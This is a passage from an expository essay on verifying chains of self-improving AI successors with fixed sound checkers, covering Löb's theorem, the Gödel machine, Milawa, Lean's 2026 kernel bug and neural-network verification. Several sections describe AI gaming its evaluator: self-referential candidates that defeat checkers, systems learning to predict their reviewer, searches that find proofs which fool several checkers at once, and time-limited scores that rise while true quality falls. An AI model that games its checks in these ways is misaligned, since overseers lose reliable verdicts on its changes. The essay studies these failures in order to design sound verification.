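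JGWeissman was therefore right that analysers don't assert their own soundness, but they can still secure a chain, because the assertion can come from outside, once, before the chain starts. Fallenstein's argument from ancestry, that the millionth AI is safe because of how it came to exist, is the induction on G. Nobody has to know the millionth AI's design in advance, but its parent must submit the finished text to A, and A must be able to analyse it.

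The argument works for safety properties but not for Steinhardt's original condition, which compares each program with the one before it. Suppose version k of a program earns nothing until step 10k and then earns k at every step. Version k + 1 eventually does better than version k, so every upgrade satisfies the condition. But if each version hands over just before its earnings begin, the chain never earns anything, which is a form of the procrastination paradox. Steinhardt also suggested that a modified program might satisfy a contract relative to the old one, such as behaving similarly enough, but small differences can accumulate. A million changes of at most 0.001 each can add up to 1,000. A fixed set of safe blocks avoids both problems because every version has to satisfy the same condition at every step.

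### When the checker accepts whatever T proves

A designer who finds A too restrictive may want a checker that accepts any program accompanied by a valid proof, in T, that the program has a suitable envelope. This is still a fixed checker, because checking such a proof is mechanical and always finishes, and it would accept many programs that A rejects. But the induction requires the checker to be sound, which here means that if T proves a program has a suitable envelope, then it has one. This is the reflection principle again, and by Löb's theorem T could prove it for every program only if T also proved that every program, including r, has a suitable envelope.

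The chain might still be safe. If everything T proves is true, then the checker is sound, and someone who trusts T can carry out the induction from outside. This is why Steinhardt's version with proofs looked safe to him. But no member of the chain that reasons only in T can prove that the whole chain is safe.

A checker can accept more programs and still be provably sound. T can prove the soundness of a checker that accepts proofs in T up to a fixed length, although the soundness proof may be long. T can also prove the soundness of a checker that accepts proofs in a weaker theory. ZFC, for instance, proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) are true, so it can prove the soundness of a checker that accepts proofs in PA. Every generation can use this same checker without an endless descent to weaker theories, because the successors don't have to prove PA sound themselves.

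A checker that accepts proofs also avoids Löb's theorem, provided that T is strong enough to prove the checker sound and the successors only have to pass it. Over-approximation is therefore not necessary for avoiding the theorem, but it is a convenient way to build such a checker because its soundness proof is well understood and it can often find the envelope without help.

If a successor's only limit on its physical actions is that it must first find a proof in PA that each action is safe, a checker based on PA still can't prove that its actions stay in the envelope. The successor needs a limit that PA can verify directly, such as code that clips every requested movement.

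### The suggester–verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares's agent with a fallback policy also passes its choices through a mechanical check. They call its clever component the suggester and the part that checks proofs the verifier. When the suggester proposes an action a after the observation o, it must attach a proof in T of the "target theorem"

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π(o)).

Here π(o) is the action the fallback policy would take, and EU gives the expected utility of an action. The agent only needs a definition of EU that a proof can use, and never has to calculate EU for a particular action.

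The design aims for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", a goal Fallenstein and Soares take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The suggester is meant to make the AI beneficial, and the cautious fallback is meant to keep it from being destructive.

Installing a successor is one of the actions the suggester can propose. If the successor will follow the policy π′, its expected utility is

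EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over every observation o′ the successor might make next. P′(o′) is the probability of o′, and EU′ is the expected utility of the action the successor then takes. The first term covers the case ∗, in which the boundary between the agent and its surroundings breaks down, so that observing and acting no longer describe what it does. External interference with its hardware might cause this.

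To prove the target theorem, the parent first considers the case where the successor always takes its own fallback action. By assumption, the total is then at least as good as the parent's fallback. The parent must then show that each action the successor actually takes is at least as good as the successor's fallback, and this step requires the reflection principle.

The trouble with Löb's theorem comes from what the proof has to establish, not from the verifier. The verifier is fixed and always finishes, and a successor could keep it unchanged. But the target theorem compares expected utilities over the whole future, so the parent has to evaluate choices that its successor will base on proofs. The checker A checks only whether the successor's own steps stay inside an envelope and whether its installations go through the gate. A parent could determine both without judging whether its successor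 will decide well.

Comparing a change with making no change can make the problem worse, as Fallenstein and Soares show for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better. They treat it as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to become another such agent. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that the fallback agent's theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory would prove the target theorem even for the best policy, which the fallback agent's suggester might propose. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback. A checker that only tests whether a program stays in its envelope doesn't make this comparison.

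Unlike A, the suggester–verifier design establishes that a change is at least as good as the fallback when it can prove the target theorem. A successor that sits still forever, or gets worse at its job with every version, can pass A as long as the world stays in a safe block without its help. The process that proposes successors must therefore judge their quality some other way, such as by testing them. Mistakes in those tests can waste effort or reduce performance, but they can't take the world out of the safe blocks.

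### Skill inside the bound and designs outside it

A successor that stays within the envelope may become skilful without limit. It can plan further ahead, learn from experience or use mathematics that its ancestors lacked. As with the temperature controller, A only needs to bound the actions the successor can take. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system will often modify itself but usually leave most of its architecture intact. If they are right, a single checker could approve many useful changes.

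The bound can still make a successor less useful. The designers choose the safe blocks at the beginning, so a later system can't take an excluded action even if it knows the action is harmless. A bound that permits more actions reduces this loss, but it relies more on the designers having found every dangerous state.

Other losses come from the checker's analysis, A, which describes programs for a particular machine in a particular language. Fallenstein and Soares mention that a self-improving system might eventually spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. A checker designed for one running program has no envelope for such a system and has to reject it. It also has to reject any program written on principles that its abstract domain can't express, even if the program is safe. This partly answers Fallenstein's challenge about the millionth AI, whose design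 can be unknown to the first AI as long as the first AI's checker can analyse it.

A parent can sometimes get around this by placing an unfamiliar planner behind a simple limit on its actions. This works when the specification concerns individual actions, such as how far an arm moves in one step. It works poorly when individually harmless actions are dangerous in combination, because a checker that treats the planner as arbitrary must assume the worst combination. To prove more, the checker has to analyse the planner, or the designers have to impose a stricter limit.

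The gate also has to cover every way a successor can start to act. A program that can't replace itself might copy new code to another computer or persuade a person to run it. So the condition "only accepted programs are running" must hold for every machine the chain can influence, which requires a much larger model of the world.

Finally, a successor can't replace A with a more precise checker just because its own tests suggest that the new one works, since A's proofs cover only chains that use A. Replacing A needs a separate argument, and if that argument assumes within T that whatever T proves is true, the Löbian obstacle returns.

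## How far the checker itself can be trusted and replaced

The argument for a safe chain of successors assumes that the designers have proved the fixed checker A sound. The thesis *Verasco* points out that a soundness bug would nullify an analyser's guarantees. Sintzoff's analysis of signs had such a bug, and rounding errors cause similar problems in verifiers for neural networks.

A system that builds successors may also trigger these bugs more often than programmers do. If it tries thousands of designs and keeps the ones A accepts, some of those may have passed only because of an error in A.

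### Running an analyser on its own code

An analyser is a program, so its designers can run it on its own source code if it is written in a language it accepts. Steinhardt was right that the analyser's own code is not a special case, but a verdict of "no memory error" on that code does not mean that the analyser's verdicts on other programs are true.

Suppose the analyser multiplies signs by looking up the answer in a table, and the table wrongly lists a negative number times zero as negative. The lookup never goes outside the table, so the code has no memory error, and a sound analyser checking for memory errors would approve it.

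To show that it is sound, the analyser A would have to check a different specification, that for every program p, if A accepts p, then no run of p reaches a forbidden state. Intervals and octagons can describe the values of A's variables while A runs, but not what p will do later, let alone what every possible p will do. An analyser that could express and prove such statements in general would be close to a full proof system, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems would become relevant to it.

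When an analyser checks its own code, even the modest result "no memory error" is weak evidence, because an analyser that misses some kind of memory error in other programs will probably miss it in its own code too. Confidence in the analyser has to come from a different tool or from a proof.

### Analysing an analyser to improve it

In *A2I* (2019), Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato developed a general theory of applying abstract interpretation to abstract interpreters, mostly to make analysers faster and more precise. For this purpose, they consider an analyser's safety properties less relevant than how its results change from one round to the next.

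The running example is a program that sets x to 0 and then adds 2 to it forever. Without widening, interval analysis gives [0, 0], [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on at the loop head and never finishes. The meta-analysis, the analysis of the analyser, treats this sequence of intervals as the behaviour it has to bound. It describes the lower bounds, and separately the upper bounds, as either a single constant or "any number". The lower bound is always 0, but the upper bound changes, so it is described as "any number". The meta-analysis reaches this result in four rounds. The result suggests keeping the lower bound and widening the upper one, which gives [0, ∞).

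An offline meta-analysis runs before or after the analysis of the program. Astrée uses one beforehand to decide which variables to group in octagons. Another kind runs afterwards and groups alarms that depend on one another. An online meta-analysis runs during the analysis and adjusts it, for instance by regrouping variables as new relations between them appear. Cousot and colleagues trace the online form back to ordinary widening, which already compares successive results to choose the next one.

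These techniques change only how an analyser searches for a post-fixpoint. A poor grouping or widening can waste time or lead to the verdict "unknown", but it can't cause a wrong acceptance, provided that F# is sound for whatever variable groups the search uses. A system could therefore let its successors rewrite much of the analyser without a new soundness proof, as long as they don't change the final test for a post-fixpoint.

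### A machine-checked proof of soundness

Verasco is a static analyser for C with a soundness proof that has been fully checked by computer. *A formally-verified C static analyzer* (Jourdan, Laporte and colleagues, 2015) presents the proof, which is written in Coq, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Verasco can combine several abstract domains, including ones that relate variables to each other. It handles most of the C99 standard, but not recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

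The theorem is that a program has no run-time errors if Verasco raises no alarm about it. Verasco works with CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof in Coq. That proof matters because an ordinary compiler could introduce an error into a program that was safe as written.

Verasco's theorem relies on a formal definition of what each C instruction does. If that definition is wrong, the theorem can be valid and still fail to describe real programs. Verasco runs as an OCaml program that Coq generates from the verified definitions, so users must also trust Coq's kernel and logic, the translation to OCaml, OCaml's compiler and the hardware.

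Verasco's specification is too narrow for approving a successor, because a program with no run-time errors can still move a robot arm somewhere it shouldn't. Approval requires an envelope that includes the state of the world. The same method could prove a checker of such envelopes sound, but its designers would need a formal model of the world as well as the definition of C. Unless they extended the proof, the successor would also have to avoid recursion and memory allocation, as the Airbus software does.

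### Checking a certificate for each verdict

Designers can make an analyser produce evidence for each verdict and have a much smaller program check that evidence, instead of proving the analyser sound. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain that in theorem proving, the program that finds a proof could be a huge piece of C code full of bugs, running on a cluster, and a bad proof would still fail the check.

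In program analysis, a post-fixpoint can serve as the certificate. The parent submits it with the successor's text, and the checker only has to test it. Testing requires no widening, narrowing or refinement, so there is less code to trust.

A soundness proof like Verasco's covers every future verdict, but someone has to repair it whenever the analyser's verified code changes. Certificates take extra time and storage for every verdict, but they let the analyser change daily without a new proof, which suits a system that keeps improving its tools. The two methods also work well together, because the small checker still needs a sound F#, and its designers can prove that F# is sound.

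Small checkers have bugs too, as shown in July 2026 by the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant and programming language widely used by mathematicians and AI companies. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The kernel dropped parts of a certain kind of definition before checking them, so a faulty definition could be used to prove anything. The Lean team released a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the bug.

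The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

Running several checkers gives less protection against a capable search than their separate error rates suggest. If two checkers each make rare, independent mistakes and proofs arrive more or less at random, both should hardly ever accept the same false proof. But an AI searching for something that both checkers accept can find the rare case where both fail.

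### Milawa's chain of provers

It may be worth replacing even the small checker, if only because checking proofs in tiny steps is slow. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its checker every time it starts. Davis and Myreen describe how it begins with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp and builds up through a series of provers, numbered levels 2 to 11, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before. Level 10, for example, can simplify a formula with conditional rewrite rules. Before a new proof checker takes over, the previous one has to accept a proof that the new one is sound.

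This looks like the kind of self-endorsement that Löb's theorem rules out, but "sound" has a weaker meaning here. Let T be the logic of the original kernel, and let □φ again mean that T proves φ. To endorse a new checker B as a source of truth, the old checker would have to prove, for every statement φ, that

if B accepts a proof of φ, then φ.

Milawa requires only that

if B accepts a proof of φ, then □φ.

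Suppose B can replace x + 0 with x everywhere in a formula in one step, while the original kernel needs a separate step for each place. To prove the weaker condition, we only need to show how to expand B's single step into the kernel's small ones. This argument only shows how to turn one proof into another, so it doesn't assume that T's theorems are true. Logicians call B a conservative extension of T because it proves nothing new, although its proofs can be far shorter.

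The method fails if B uses a stronger theory. Suppose B accepts everything T proves and also has the axiom that T is consistent. If T is consistent, B proves a statement that T cannot, so Milawa's condition is false. The old checker would have to show instead that B's theorems are true. Since these include all of T's theorems, it would have to prove the reflection principle for T, which a consistent T can't prove, by Löb's theorem.

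Conservative extension still requires some trust. When B accepts a proof of φ, the old checker's work shows that T proves □φ, and Milawa then treats φ itself as proved. Weaver let his imaginary machine take the same step. T cannot prove that this step is always safe, because a consistent theory can still prove that a proof exists when none does.

Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate proof assistant for higher-order logic, to prove that Milawa never proves a false statement, no matter how anyone uses its mechanism for replacing checkers. Their theorem covers the logic, the kernel and the Lisp system that runs it, down to 8,200 lines of machine code. It leaves out a 200-line C program that sets up the memory, and it depends on HOL4 and on a model of how the processor works.

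The condition could be adapted to checkers of successors. A new analyser would qualify if, for every program it accepts, some certificate exists that the old checker would also accept. Such an analyser could use new search methods, and might approve in a minute a successor that the old analyser would have failed to verify after a day. But it could not accept a program whose safety depends on a kind of invariant that cannot be translated into the old checker's terms.

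### Reflection in HOL

A system needs an extra assumption to give a stronger guarantee. The best-developed example is *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), which implements the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" for higher-order logic (HOL) inside HOL4. Since HOL cannot prove itself consistent, Fallenstein and Kumar added an assumption that HOL has a large enough type, meaning a collection of objects. They designed it to match a common assumption in set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones.

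Their construction uses two copies of the logic. The outer one is HOL4 itself, and the inner one is a description of HOL within HOL4. The argument from a proof to the truth of φ has these steps:

1. The inner logic has a proof of its copy of φ.
2. An earlier theorem, which built on John Harrison's work, shows that anything the inner logic proves is true in every model, meaning every interpretation that satisfies its axioms.
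3. The large-cardinal assumption provides one particular model, in which the inner symbols stand for copies of the outer objects.
4. The copy of φ is true in that model, so φ is true outside it.

Step 4 took the most work, because nobody could write the correspondence by hand for every formula. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that goes through a formula from its smallest parts upwards and, for each part, produces a theorem that the inner version means the same as the outer one. Given "the number after x", for instance, it proves that the inner expression denotes the copy of x + 1. HOL4 checks each theorem, so an error in the program would make a proof fail rather than produce a false theorem. The program can't handle formulas about the universe of sets that contains the model, because that universe has no copy inside itself.

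The result works in only one direction. The outer logic uses the large-cardinal assumption, which the inner logic lacks, so the inner logic cannot repeat the argument. A parent could trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, much as a parent using T₇ can trust one using T₆, but that successor could not trust a copy of itself.

To allow repeated replacement, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), an interview with Kumar, describes this as requiring an agent to prove an action safe for some number of steps, without the proof system ever being given that number. Parametric polymorphism uses its unspecified number κ in a similar way.

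Kumar's team tried to apply this to agents in Botworld, a simple simulated world. They built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned what a prototype agent would require. The reflection principle was working software by 2015, but the theorem about a self-replacing agent was still too much work for the team. Kumar told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking.

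### What machine-checked proofs cost in 2026

AI agents have since made large formal proofs much faster to produce. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages, and mathematicians began a multi-year community effort to formalise it in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, produced a complete formalisation in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

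*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents did it again two months later, in 28.7 hours. The second attempt used a third of the first's roughly 6 billion output tokens (the word fragments a model writes). Its proof was one-seventh as long, and no researcher directed the work. The comparison somewhat favours the second team, because it started with 47 lemmas that the first had already proved and a list of 59 intermediate milestones.

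The largest formalisation project so far is a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and filled roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom Math staff directed dozens of agents, which completed the formal proof in 24 days using 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proofs. If experts missed gaps in the proof of a famous theorem for decades, a new analyser's pen-and-paper soundness proof deserves some suspicion too.

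These projects formalised arguments that people had already worked out. Proving an ordinary abstract interpreter sound is similar, because the general proof dates from the 1970s and the remaining work is mostly long and detailed. A new abstract domain might need new mathematics, and the time taken to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem does not help estimate how long that would take.

Claude has also written a real checker and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. Lean's developers added this kernel, called con-leche, after the bugs of the summer. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory is itself consistent. Con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and it executes about 30 per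 cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but the compiler and runtime that con-leche uses could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, Joachim Breitner, who had supervised the work, used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a fault, so checking a proof with both versions should expose a fault in Lean's.

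A system could now plausibly produce a new soundness proof each time it needs a better checker, whereas in 2019 such a proof would have taken a research team years. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove the limit set by Gödel's theorem, and con-leche still needed an assumption about set theory, just as Fallenstein and Kumar needed a large cardinal assumption.

People must also still read what the agents have proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. It warns that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has yet done them systematically. For a checker of successors, someone must read the theorem and every definition it uses, including the definition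 of what the machine does when it runs a program, but nobody has to read millions of lines of proof.

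## Successors that depend on the checker's verdict, and long chains of updates

A successor can contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code and choose its behaviour based on the verdict. Fallenstein used a program like this to argue against Steinhardt's condition, and Moser and colleagues use one to prove that no checker can accept every improvement and nothing else. A sound checker that can return "unknown" avoids this problem, but it fails to accept infinitely many good successors. Over a long chain of updates, it also protects only what is in its specification.

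### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues give every program p a score J(p), which is 1 if p stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A candidate q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A checker V reads p and q, always stops, and accepts or rejects q as a replacement for p. Here, V is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

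Suppose V is both sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The proof needs a candidate q that runs V on p and q itself, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete.

q can refer to its own text because of Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable function f that turns one program's text into another's, some program q computes the same function as f(q). Here f(e) is the text of a program that runs V on p and e and then outputs the opposite of the verdict. Computing f only requires pasting e into a template, so the theorem applies, and the resulting q is the candidate.

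The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as not all programs score the same. Such scores include success rates on a benchmark and expected reward in a simulated world.

Unlike Rice's theorem alone, the proof also constructs a specific program that defeats the checker. Moser and colleagues see this program as the formal counterpart of an AI that games its evaluator. To build something similar, a real system would have to predict its reviewer. It could learn to do this by asking the reviewer directly, watching which proposals pass, or reading the reviewer's comments.

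### Search, randomness and secrecy

A system that can find one improvement might not need to judge every candidate. Suppose a search procedure S reads p and the code of a program that lists proposals. S must return an improvement from the list whenever there is one, and must never return a listed proposal that is not an improvement.

Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all p. On input 0, q runs S on this list, outputs 0 if S chooses q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If S chooses q, it has chosen a program that isn't an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

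Letting the checker toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a checker always stops, whatever the coins show, and gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. For any given input, there are only finitely many possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary program could go through them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete checker without any randomness, which is impossible.

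Hiding the checker's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. If the checker stores earlier cases, a bad candidate exists for each state of its memory. The theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a person, because such a checker isn't a fixed computation.

### What a sound checker does with the same candidate

The safety version of this candidate is a program d that runs the checker A on its own text. If A accepts, d enters a forbidden state, and otherwise it stops harmlessly. A sound checker can't accept d, so it rejects d. This rejection is a false alarm, because it makes d harmless, but it isn't a contradiction.

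An abstract interpreter would raise this alarm through ordinary loss of precision. To rule out the forbidden branch, A would have to determine its own verdict on d. It can't do this by simulating its whole run on d, because that run would contain another simulation of the same run, and so on. A sound analysis therefore has to follow the branches for both verdicts, and it finds the forbidden state in one of them. A different checker could accept d after running A on it and confirming that A rejects it.

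Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if its other answers are never wrong, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. Suppose a successor d is harmful exactly when the checker A accepts it. If A accepted d, then d would be harmful and A would have been wrong. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that d is harmless, even though A can never accept it. Designers can add d to A as a special case, but the new checker then has its own version of d that it can't accept.

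Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate, trusted system cannot solve every problem that people can provably solve. This worst-case result seems to limit a chain of successors only slightly, because a useful successor does not need to query the checker about itself. It does need verdicts on the programs it proposes to install, but the gate's built-in rule covers those.

### The Gödel machine

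Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (*Gödel Machines*, 2003) is the standard example of a system that accepts only proved improvements. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the machine's initial code, and whatever is known about the environment.

The searcher produces pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only if the proof ends in a target theorem. This theorem states that switching to the rewrite at a certain time t has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. A short routine checks that there is still time before t, waits, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace almost all the software, including the proof searcher.

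If the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher can still find other rewrites later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for one of them. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. For the rewrite to help in practice, the axioms must also describe the real machine and its surroundings correctly.

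Some target theorems may be easy to prove because the proof only has to show which option is better. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may clearly be worth the moment it takes to install the change, even if nobody can calculate the expected utility of either option.

The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber says this should not worry us, because without a proof people couldn't do much either. Panigrahy and Sharan's example weakens that argument, since a person who trusts a system can sometimes prove something the system can't.

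Moser and colleagues show that proof-checking gates miss infinitely many improvements even without a time limit on the search for proofs. A program can list every pair (p, q) for which a given theory proves that q improves on p, but no program can list every pair for which this is true. If one could, we could use the list to decide whether any given program p outputs 1, which would solve a version of the halting problem. We would take a q that outputs 1, run p, and wait until either p output 1 or (p, q) appeared on the list. The theory must therefore miss some true pairs. It must miss infinitely many, because a program could add any finite number of missing pairs to its list.

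The same reasoning shows that some safe programs have no proof of safety. If they all had one, we could search for a proof and a bad run at the same time and always learn whether a program is safe, which is impossible. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, also prove that any search that must eventually stop misses infinitely many provable statements, however good the model that suggests the proofs. A better model only finds more proofs within the same budget.

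### Improvement under a time limit

Limiting the evaluation to T steps makes the score computable. Moser and colleagues' search procedure runs each of a fixed number of candidates for up to T steps and returns the first one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referential candidate no longer defeats the procedure, because it would have to run the whole procedure to learn what the procedure will choose. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate would time out and score 0.

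The method extends to agents that interact with a simulated world if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and the computer can calculate every probability and reward exactly. But the computation grows quickly, since 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps can produce 10²⁰ histories to evaluate.

Every update in a chain can raise the time-limited score while the agent gets worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that involves no self-reference or adversary. The chain has four versions, p₀ to p₃, and there are six tasks, each with 1 as the correct output. The true score counts all correct answers, while the time-limited score counts only those that arrive within T steps. Slow answers miss the limit because the program idles for T + 1 steps before giving them.

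| Version | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. The checker detects only the gains, so it accepts all three. A longer time limit would reveal the wrong answers, and Moser and colleagues suggest using one occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system adapts its proposals to the schedule of these longer tests.

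A sound over-approximation covers runs of any length, so it doesn't miss a fault that appears only after long idling. Suppose the specification is "the program never gives a wrong answer". An analysis can accept p₀ by showing that p₀ can only output 1, however long it idles. Any sound checker rejects p₁, because p₁ gives a wrong answer on one task.

But this specification doesn't require the program to answer. Suppose each version runs forever on the tasks it would have got wrong. No version ever gives a wrong answer, so all four satisfy the specification, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. "Every task eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, but adding a deadline turns it into one. If the specification requires a correct answer to every task within 3T steps, and p₀ is fast enough to meet that deadline, the changed p₁ fails.

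The deadline must stay the same for the whole chain. If each version could take twice as long as the one before, the tenth update could take 1,024 times as long as the original program. A fixed specification prevents this drift, but properties it doesn't cover can still get worse.

Over a long chain of updates, a checker that relies on statistical evidence may also have to reject almost all safe updates to keep wrong acceptances rare. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* considers checkers that accept or reject an update based on measured features, when safe and unsafe updates can have similar features. In one calculation, the features of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. To expect at most one wrong acceptance per million unsafe updates, the checker has to be so strict that it accepts only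 about 87 per million safe ones. The paper compares this with about 500,000 per million for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe update. This assumes the verifier can prove half of the safe updates safe, which may be optimistic.

### Whether the recent impossibility results cover "unknown"

Several papers from 2026 reach much more pessimistic conclusions about verifying AI, but most of their results assume that the checker is complete or that it sees only a program's outputs.

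*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast, although any two are possible together. Its examples of sound and fast procedures include an abstract interpreter that works on a limited range of inputs.

Part of Agarwal's argument applies only to testing. In the main example, a program outputs 1 when its input is greater than a number θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 unless a test input falls between them. But a static analyser reads the code, so it can look up θ.

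*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a similar three-way limit for a fixed system. For unlimited inputs, it relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. For finite machines, it uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the first-order statements that hold in every finite structure. No checker can correctly decide every specification across all possible finite machines. A checker can exhaustively search one fixed finite machine, though this may take far too long. These results still allow a sound checker that can return "unknown", because such a checker is not complete.

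The dynamic result concerns a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. One premise is that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe. Most safety specifications don't satisfy this premise, since a program that does nothing breaks no prohibition. But the proof can do without it, because Rice's theorem applies whenever Φ changes the safety of some programs but not others, provided that both safety and the effect of Φ depend only on what a program computes.

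The result does not apply to a checker that may answer "unknown", because such a checker does not have to decide every case. The gate's task is also easier, because it reads the next version before that version runs and keeps the old program if the checker rejects the new one.

The paper accepts that restricting Φ can avoid the theorem, though this limits self-improvement to some extent. It also argues that separate certificates for each version never provide a guarantee for the whole chain. That is true if each certificate covers only one program's own behaviour. In the fixed-checker argument, each certificate also covers what the program can install, so together the certificates do guarantee the whole chain, even if the successors never stop changing.

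Another of the paper's theorems covers checkers that observe a program on finitely many inputs and accept it if everything they observe is correct. A program can always pass such a checker by behaving well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a sound static analyser doesn't accept a program on that basis. The paper also dismisses checkers that sometimes reject a program whose observed behaviour is entirely correct as giving no basis for trust, but false alarms don't make a sound checker's acceptances less reliable.

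Finally, the paper argues that having one AI supervise another leads to an endless regress. According to the paper, an adequate supervisor must be able to represent everything the supervised system can do, so it must be a general AI that needs its own supervisor. But the checker for the tank controller only had to establish that each temperature change stayed within the permitted range, however the controller chose it. The paper's theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a fixed checker does not.

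## Abstract domains for neural networks

If a few lines of ordinary code limit a neural network's outputs, as in the tank controller, a checker can ignore what happens inside the network. But it has to bound the network itself when the specification depends on what the network computes.

Neural networks are easier to bound than ordinary code in one respect. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, treat a network as a program without loops, a list of assignments that each run once, so the analyser can go through the list in order without widening. If the network runs repeatedly, as a controller does, the loop around it still needs a post-fixpoint.

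A neural network can contain millions of real-valued variables. An octagon analysis of a million variables would need a table with 4 trillion entries, and polyhedra scale even worse. Congruences rarely help because the values are not whole numbers. An analyser of ordinary programs can take thresholds and predicates from tests that a programmer wrote, such as "below 100", but a network contains only learned weights, and nobody can tell from a weight such as 0.031 what it is for. The analyser therefore has to compute a bound for every variable mechanically, using domains that scale to that many variables.

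### The network verification problem

A ReLU network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector v from the previous layer, computes Wv + b, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every entry, though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each entry is called a unit. Training sets the weights W and the biases b.

Verifying a network f means determining whether f(x) lies in a set Y of permitted outputs for every x in a set X of inputs. The usual case is local robustness. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest. X contains every input within distance ε of an example, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores highest. To prove robustness, a verifier shows that the correct label's score minus each other score is positive throughout X.

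The input set X can be enormous even for a small image. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter, producing more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images.

Robustness requires only that the answer stay the same near known examples, which is a weak specification for a successor. But X and Y can also describe situations and actions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They proved, for instance, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

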